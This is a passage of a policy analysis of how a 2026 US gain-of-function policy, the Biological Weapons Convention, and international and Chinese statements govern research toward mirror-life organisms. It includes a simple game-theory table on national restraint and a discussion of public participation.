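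So a private donor could pay a US university to try to make a mirror organism, and the policy would not forbid it as long as the university reported the project. The first footnote acknowledges that "additional statutory action is required" to stop such research by all US organisations, and says that a group of officials will look at ways to manage the risks of privately funded work.

Federally funded scientists who violate the policy, and their institutions, can lose their current funding and be ineligible for federal life science money for up to five years. A researcher who realises that a project may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A new review board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work falls outside the policy. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under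 the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money dishonestly.

Five years without federal money would severely damage most university biology departments, so they have strong reasons to watch their own staff. A company with plenty of private money has much less to fear. The penalties therefore put more pressure on universities, where research is already open, than on the places where a secret or commercial project would be most likely.

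The prohibition mostly does not cover purely computational research. Scientists can simulate how a mirror bacterium would fare in soil, or use software to design new biological agents, as long as the proposal doesn't include plans to make the result. Keeping simulation unrestricted makes it easier to do most of the research that could show whether the danger is real. However, the policy leaves simulations aimed at designing an organism to a group of officials who will monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

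### Does the definition fit something that does not exist?

The policy takes its definition of a biological agent from the US law on biological weapons. The definition covers any microorganism or infectious material, and any natural, engineered or synthetic component of one, if it can cause death, disease or other harm to a living thing, or damage supplies or natural resources.

A mirror bacterium would be a microorganism, and the definition does not require an agent to have ordinary handedness. It does require an agent to be capable of harm, and scientists dispute whether a mirror bacterium would be. Someone who shared Ellington's view that a mirror bacterium would survive poorly outside the laboratory might argue that it would not meet this requirement. The footnote is also oddly placed under the first outcome, which concerns making an agent more harmful, because no mirror bacterium exists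 yet.

Under the footnote, creating a mirror organism counts, which mostly settles these problems because officials do not have to show first that the organism would be dangerous. A lawyer could still object to the wording, but the intention is plain, and a funding agency needs much less certainty to refuse a grant than a court needs to convict someone.

The policy does not define "mirror organism", so it is less clear what counts as one. Unlike the UK roundtable's wording, it would let a researcher argue that something very simple that multiplied was not an organism. It would also be unclear whether a cell with both ordinary and mirror parts counted. Agencies could remove most of this doubt by adding a sentence about self-reproduction.

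### Is enabling research a "potential" case?

The policy has a second category, potential dangerous gain-of-function research, which covers work that could lead to one of the seven outcomes. Agencies may fund such work if the review board concludes that it does not meet the full definition. Whether a mirror ribosome belongs in this category matters a great deal because it is the most disputed component.

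There are two arguments for leaving mirror ribosome research out. First, research in this category must involve a biological agent. A mirror ribosome is harmless by itself, and it could hardly be a harmful component of a microorganism that nobody has made. Second, under the policy, an outcome counts as a potential one only if experts would expect it "with a non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that are technically possible but highly unlikely. Few experts would expect a mirror ribosome project today to result in a mirror organism.

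But other parts of the policy could be read more broadly. Researchers must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones, and the serious consequences it covers can include an information hazard. A mirror ribosome is mainly an information hazard, because somebody else might use the method. A cautious compliance officer could conclude that a paper explaining how to make one creates such a hazard and send the project for review.

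The narrower reading seems better, since the definition depends on what the research itself could result in. If it is right, the policy prohibits creating mirror organisms but leaves nearly all enabling research unrestricted, including some that the 2024 group wanted to prevent. If the wider reading prevails, a chemist would need a risk assessment, a plan to reduce the risks, and a review that the board should finish within 90 days where practicable. The policy would then have unintentionally created roughly the case-by-case licensing that many people at the workshop David Gillum helped to organise wanted.

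The test could also give a different answer in ten years. Researchers must keep checking their projects, so one that was unlikely to lead to a mirror organism when it started might later become a potential case because other people had filled in the missing steps. It makes sense for the rule to tighten as the danger grows, but nobody would announce the change, and universities would probably notice it at different times. The gates proposed for mirror biology are better in this respect because everyone would know when the field had reached one.

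The review board may not be well suited to these cases. The policy lists the expertise the board should have, which includes microbiology, clinical medicine, law enforcement and ethics but not chemistry, immunology or ecology. The board can add other fields, but without those three it would find it hard to judge how useful a mirror component was or how dangerous a mirror organism would be.

### Guidance and critics

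Much depends on how agencies interpret the policy. It gave them 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to set up the review board and 120 days, until 17 November, to send universities guidance on oversight. Departments have until 16 January 2027 to issue guidance suited to their own work and write the rules into every grant. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also gave mid-November as the implementation date.

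In a notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH announced the policy and said it was working with the rest of the government to carry it out. According to the Pandora Report (2026), a biosecurity newsletter from George Mason University, Gillum and a colleague, Rebecca Moritz, were still asking scientists and compliance staff in late September what the guidance should contain, where the rules needed to be clearer and where they would be hard to apply.

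NIH has also proposed a separate biosafety policy that could affect mirror biology. The proposal, described in *Request for Comment* (2026) and open for comment until 19 October, would replace the guidelines that grew out of the recombinant DNA debate, cover all biological hazards and reduce the paperwork for low-risk research. If the new policy clearly stated that ordinary mirror molecules are low-risk, it would help chemists, whatever happens to the policy on dangerous research.

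A presidential order suspended potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in 2025, and the suspension continues until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the review. If a university put a mirror component in that category now, the chemist could not just wait a few weeks for a review and then start work.

Marc Lipsitch's complaint that the policy could prove too lax or too strict fits the part about mirror life well. That part could be too lax because it leaves out privately funded research, and too strict because a cautious university could apply it to components. Gigi Gronvall's charge that the policy is meant to chill research on infectious disease fits less well, since there is currently no federally funded project to make a mirror organism that the rule could stop. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists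 who support tighter rules fear the vague wording will make it harder to tell what the government will fund.

Some of the policy's vagueness is deliberate. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb 2026), written for a federation of US biological societies, explains that the government replaced earlier rules, which applied to a limited list of pathogens, with an approach based on the possible consequences of research. A list of species would not have worked for mirror organisms in general, because none exist. But the policy does name mirror organisms in a footnote, which is in effect a list with one entry and is clearer than most of the rest of the policy.

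### Why a law would add something

A future president could quickly drop the policy, which itself replaced a 2024 policy and oversight rules from 2012, 2014 and 2017. The White House must review the current policy at least every four years, which makes it easy to correct. Mirror life may be possible in ten to thirty years, so the president who made the policy will no longer be in office when it is first needed.

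A law would last longer, and it could cover companies, private donors and universities. The Chinese news site 虎嗅网 reported in September 2026 that no government had yet passed a law banning mirror life research, and that US officials would need Congress to approve new controls on privately funded work. The US law on biological weapons already applies to everyone in the country, but it targets people who develop or keep dangerous agents without a peaceful purpose, and a company that wanted mirror bacteria to make drugs would say its purpose was peaceful.

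Sana Zakaria told Ireland that many scientists and officials initially feel self-regulation may be sufficient. After RAND takes them through scenarios, such as synthetic biology becoming widely available or rivalry between states leading to a new biological weapon, many conclude that present rules are too weak. This suggests they had not thought through how the rules could fail. But a vivid story can make a danger seem more likely than it is, so their change of mind is not strong evidence that the rules will fail.

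A law would work best if it were narrow. It could forbid anyone to create a self-reproducing mirror organism, define that term, and state that work on mirror molecules remains legal. Laws are slow to change, as couples in Germany who needed the mitochondrial procedure would have found. That is acceptable in a ban on the organism but would be a drawback in a rule about components, which funders or a regulator could cover with conditions that expire. Leaving components out of the bill would also avoid the dispute that defeated the US bills on cloning.

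### What international bodies can do

UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, a body of independent experts, recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells. The recommendation is not binding, but a government that wants to act can cite it as a respectable source, and it would embarrass a government that announced a project to make mirror life. It would have no effect on a government that kept its project secret.

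The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board concluded that "the creation of mirror life could pose a catastrophic threat to humanity". It called for governments to work together, for instance in a dedicated global forum, to agree on red lines well before anyone can make a mirror organism. The World Health Organization has published a short explanation of the risks, according to GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter from groups that work on global catastrophic biological risks. Neither the board nor the WHO can inspect laboratories or impose penalties.

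Paul-Enguerrand Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately declared a moratorium. He thought it should be uncontroversial to ask people not to do research that leads directly to mirror life. He is probably right, but a moratorium without government backing would mostly bind people who already agree with it.

The only treaty that comes close to the subject is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and now includes nearly every country. It forbids countries to develop, produce or keep biological agents, whatever their origin, in types or quantities that have no justification for peaceful purposes. It would clearly cover a mirror bacterium made as a weapon, because it restricts agents by purpose.

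The Biological Weapons Convention leaves a large gap because it prohibits work according to its purpose. Research to understand how cells work, produce drugs or develop defences is peaceful, and the treaty does not forbid it merely because an accident would be catastrophic. Most people who have wanted to make mirror life had such purposes. The convention would therefore apply to someone who made it as a weapon, but not to a company that underestimated the danger of its peaceful research.

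Ireland mentions a proposal from RAND's scenarios to ban mirror cells through the convention. Its members could do this without rewriting the treaty by agreeing at a regular review conference that no peaceful purpose could justify a mirror organism. But they normally decide by consensus, so a single government could block the step, perhaps for reasons unrelated to mirror life.

Enforcement is weaker still. The convention has no inspectors, and an attempt to agree on a system of checks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. This is a good reason not to rely on a signature alone, though Soviet leaders expected to be able to control their weapons, and it would be much less reasonable to expect that of mirror bacteria.

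### Britain, Europe and China

The UK government has promised, in a report on its biological security strategy, to work towards identifying and reducing the risks of mirror life, including through international discussions. This promise does not restrict anything yet. European action has mostly come from scientists and advisers, including Germany's biological safety committee. The EU has little power to regulate science directly, but it funds a lot of research, so its easiest step would be to rule out funding for mirror life.

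China matters more than any other country outside the United States, because Ting Zhu's laboratory is among the leaders in making mirror molecules and Chinese public money has supported such work. In February 2026 the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association and NTI called for national and international frameworks to guard against mirror life, "reaffirming the shared view that such organisms should never be created". The two leaders of the organisations' dialogue, including Jaime Yassif, then a vice president of NTI, signed the statement.

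The word "never" makes this statement stricter than the 2024 Science article and the 2025 Asilomar statement, which both leave open the possibility of reassuring evidence. The two organisations therefore asked for a ban rather than a moratorium, which is temporary. Neither organisation is a government, and their statement does not commit any Chinese ministry or funder. But a Chinese arms control association is unlikely to sign something its government strongly opposes, so the statement is encouraging evidence about China's attitude.

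The Carnegie Endowment's Mirror Life Policy Working Group is trying to turn such agreement into proposals that governments could adopt. It aims to prevent mirror life while guiding useful work on mirror molecules, and it plans to recommend where the limits should go and who should set them. Its four leaders are Margaret Hamburg, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration; Wilmot James, a former South African member of parliament; Maria Leptin, the president of the European Research Council; and Chenli Liu, who runs a Chinese Academy of Sciences institute in Shenzhen. As of June 2026, the group had not published its report.

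The mix of countries is a strength, and Leptin and Liu each know from experience how a large research system works. All four are taking part as individuals, so their agreement would not commit their institutions. James and Liu signed the 2024 warning, and the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund provides the group's administrative support, so the group can't be considered neutral about whether mirror life is dangerous. It could still be fair about where to draw the line for components, particularly if it listened to Zhu.

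### "Others will do it anyway"

A national restriction on mirror-life research is not necessarily pointless if another country goes ahead. A common objection to any national restriction is that another country will go ahead regardless, so the country that holds back gives up the benefits and remains exposed to the danger. It would remain exposed, because a mirror bacterium that escaped in one country could reach others.

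Suppose, using invented numbers, that a mirror organism is worth 5 units to the country that makes it, that each country would lose 1,000 units if one were released, and that every country that makes one creates a separate 10 per cent chance of a release. The table shows a country's expected gain or loss.

| | The other country holds back | The other country makes one |
|---|---|---|
| This country holds back | 0 | −100 |
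| This country makes one | −95 | −185 |

Holding back is better in both columns. If the other country goes ahead, making a second organism raises the chance of a release from 10 to 19 per cent and adds very little benefit. This differs from an ordinary arms race, where a country that disarms alone may be unable to defend itself against its rival.

The result changes if the country thinks the danger is small. With a release chance of one in a thousand, making the organism would be worth about 4 if the other country held back and about 3 if it did not, compared with 0 and −1 for holding back. The two choices are worth the same at a release chance of around one in two hundred. So a government's choice in this example depends on how large it thinks the risk is, and hardly at all on whether it trusts its rival. Persuading a government that the danger is real would do more to make it hold back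 than promising to match its restraint.

In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (RAND, 31 July 2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues similarly expect that some people might pursue mirror life because they reject the scientific warnings, believe they can control the risk, or think it could be a controllable weapon. Evidence could change all three beliefs. The strategy therefore begins with the United States engaging other scientific powers, above all China, through open collaboration and shared assessments of the risk.

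They also want the United States to commit clearly to not developing mirror life, even if it suspects that somebody else is doing so. The table shows the basic reason, and Britain's atomic bomb project suggests another, since Joseph Rotblat's exaggerated fear of a German bomb helped to start it. If a government started a defensive mirror-life programme because of a false suspicion, its rival would then be right to suspect it of developing mirror life.

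A country that held back from making mirror organisms would have no samples of its own for testing treatments if it faced a hostile one. That is a real disadvantage, but by then the hostile organism would exist, and researchers could study it if they obtained it. Relman objected to making one beforehand, and doing so would also show a rival that the makers did not take the warning seriously.

Better defences would save lives if prevention failed, but Kalra and colleagues treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies". One reason may be that defences change the calculation in the table. If a country expected its own protection to cut its loss from 1,000 to 30, a 10 per cent chance of release would mean an expected loss of 3, less than the 5 it could gain. It might then go ahead while everybody else remained exposed. Research on defences is safer if its results are available to everyone,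 because no country would then be better protected than the rest.

Openness is central to the strategy for the same reason. Kalra and colleagues think secrecy is impossible to maintain, because the materials and skills are spread around the world, and that it would make countries more suspicious of one another. Governments can still keep dangerous methods out of print while being open about which laboratories are working on what and letting foreign scientists visit them.

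The strategy is less convincing about timing. Kalra and colleagues argue that adaptive governance, in which rules change as a technology develops, offers little protection because there are few reliable early signs that someone is close to making a mirror organism. On that view, Zhu's checkpoint and the evidence gates might come too late. They are right that waiting for the first organism would be useless. But they also recommend monitoring and verification, which would be of little use without such signs. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), a summary of the project, even describes its researchers as assessing how close science is to mirror life. The sensible conclusion is to forbid making the organism now and to use evidence gates for work on components, where researchers mostly publish and others can follow their progress.

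The US policy only partly fits this advice. It prohibits federal funding for creating mirror organisms, which is close to the commitment that RAND wants, and it calls for such research to stop worldwide. But it also bars federal funding for life science research involving countries of concern, which include China, according to 虎嗅网. American and Chinese scientists could not use US federal grants for a joint experiment on how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. They could not use them for a joint computer simulation either, because the exemption for computational work does not apply when such countries take part.

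The policy does not prohibit international collaboration, so scientists and officials can still meet. A foundation could pay for the joint experiments, which would be a much better use of its limited money than refusing projects that nobody is proposing. The policy also lets officials ask for a faster review of research that is critical to national security. A faster review does not lift the prohibition, but a suspicious foreign government might see it as a loophole, so US officials would do well to rule out mirror organisms explicitly.

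The objection that others will go ahead is much stronger for components than for the organism, which each country has good reason to restrict on its own. A country that gave up mirror ribosomes would lose a real medical benefit, and if Zhu's laboratory made one anyway, the danger would be only slightly delayed. Patients in the first country might then buy the drugs from China. Kalra and colleagues warn against actions that could set off competition in the technologies that enable mirror life. A one-sided ban could do that as easily as a subsidy, because it would give other countries a lead they would want to keep. A restriction on components therefore needs the few countries with laboratories able to make them to agree first.

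### Who else should have a say

Scientists have led almost all of this discussion, but how much danger people should accept in return for cheaper drugs is not a scientific question. Zakaria told Ireland that someone needs to identify the "acceptable levels of risk we as a society are willing to take on" and make clear who is responsible for watching for warning signs.

Countries without advanced laboratories will not decide whether anyone makes mirror life, but a bacterium that infected crops and livestock might hurt them most, since many of their people depend on farming. The organisers of the present debate have done more to include these countries than the organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference did. A global health security conference in Kuala Lumpur in June 2026 drew delegates from 88 countries and territories and included discussion of how to govern mirror biology, and the Mirror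 Biology Dialogues Fund was planning meetings with Africa's national science academies. A conference in Singapore, due on 28 September, was to focus on policy.

However, the same fund supported sessions for immunologists and national ethics councils in 2026, as well as the Kuala Lumpur discussions. According to the University of Kent, it also helped to pay for the Gillum workshop, along with an NIH grant. These events reach more people but do not offer a wider choice of host, and people who doubt the warning may feel like outsiders. Work with other funding helps a little. RAND used its own money for the policymakers' guide by Glickstein and colleagues, who wanted officials to start from the same facts, although one of the guide's writers signed the 2024 warning.

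Parker and colleagues want governments to lead public communication and adapt their messages to different audiences. That would help people understand the risk, but it would not let them influence decisions. The US policy is weak on public influence. It encourages universities to include local residents on their review committees but does not require it, and the national board's list of members includes ethicists and police but no patients, farmers or members of the public.

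Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed in the 1970s that a panel of residents could deal with a technical dispute about genetic engineering. A similar panel could judge whether a wider margin of safety justifies delaying some mirror drugs by a few years, though it could not usefully vote on whether immune systems would recognise a mirror bacterium. Patients waiting for those drugs should be on the panel.
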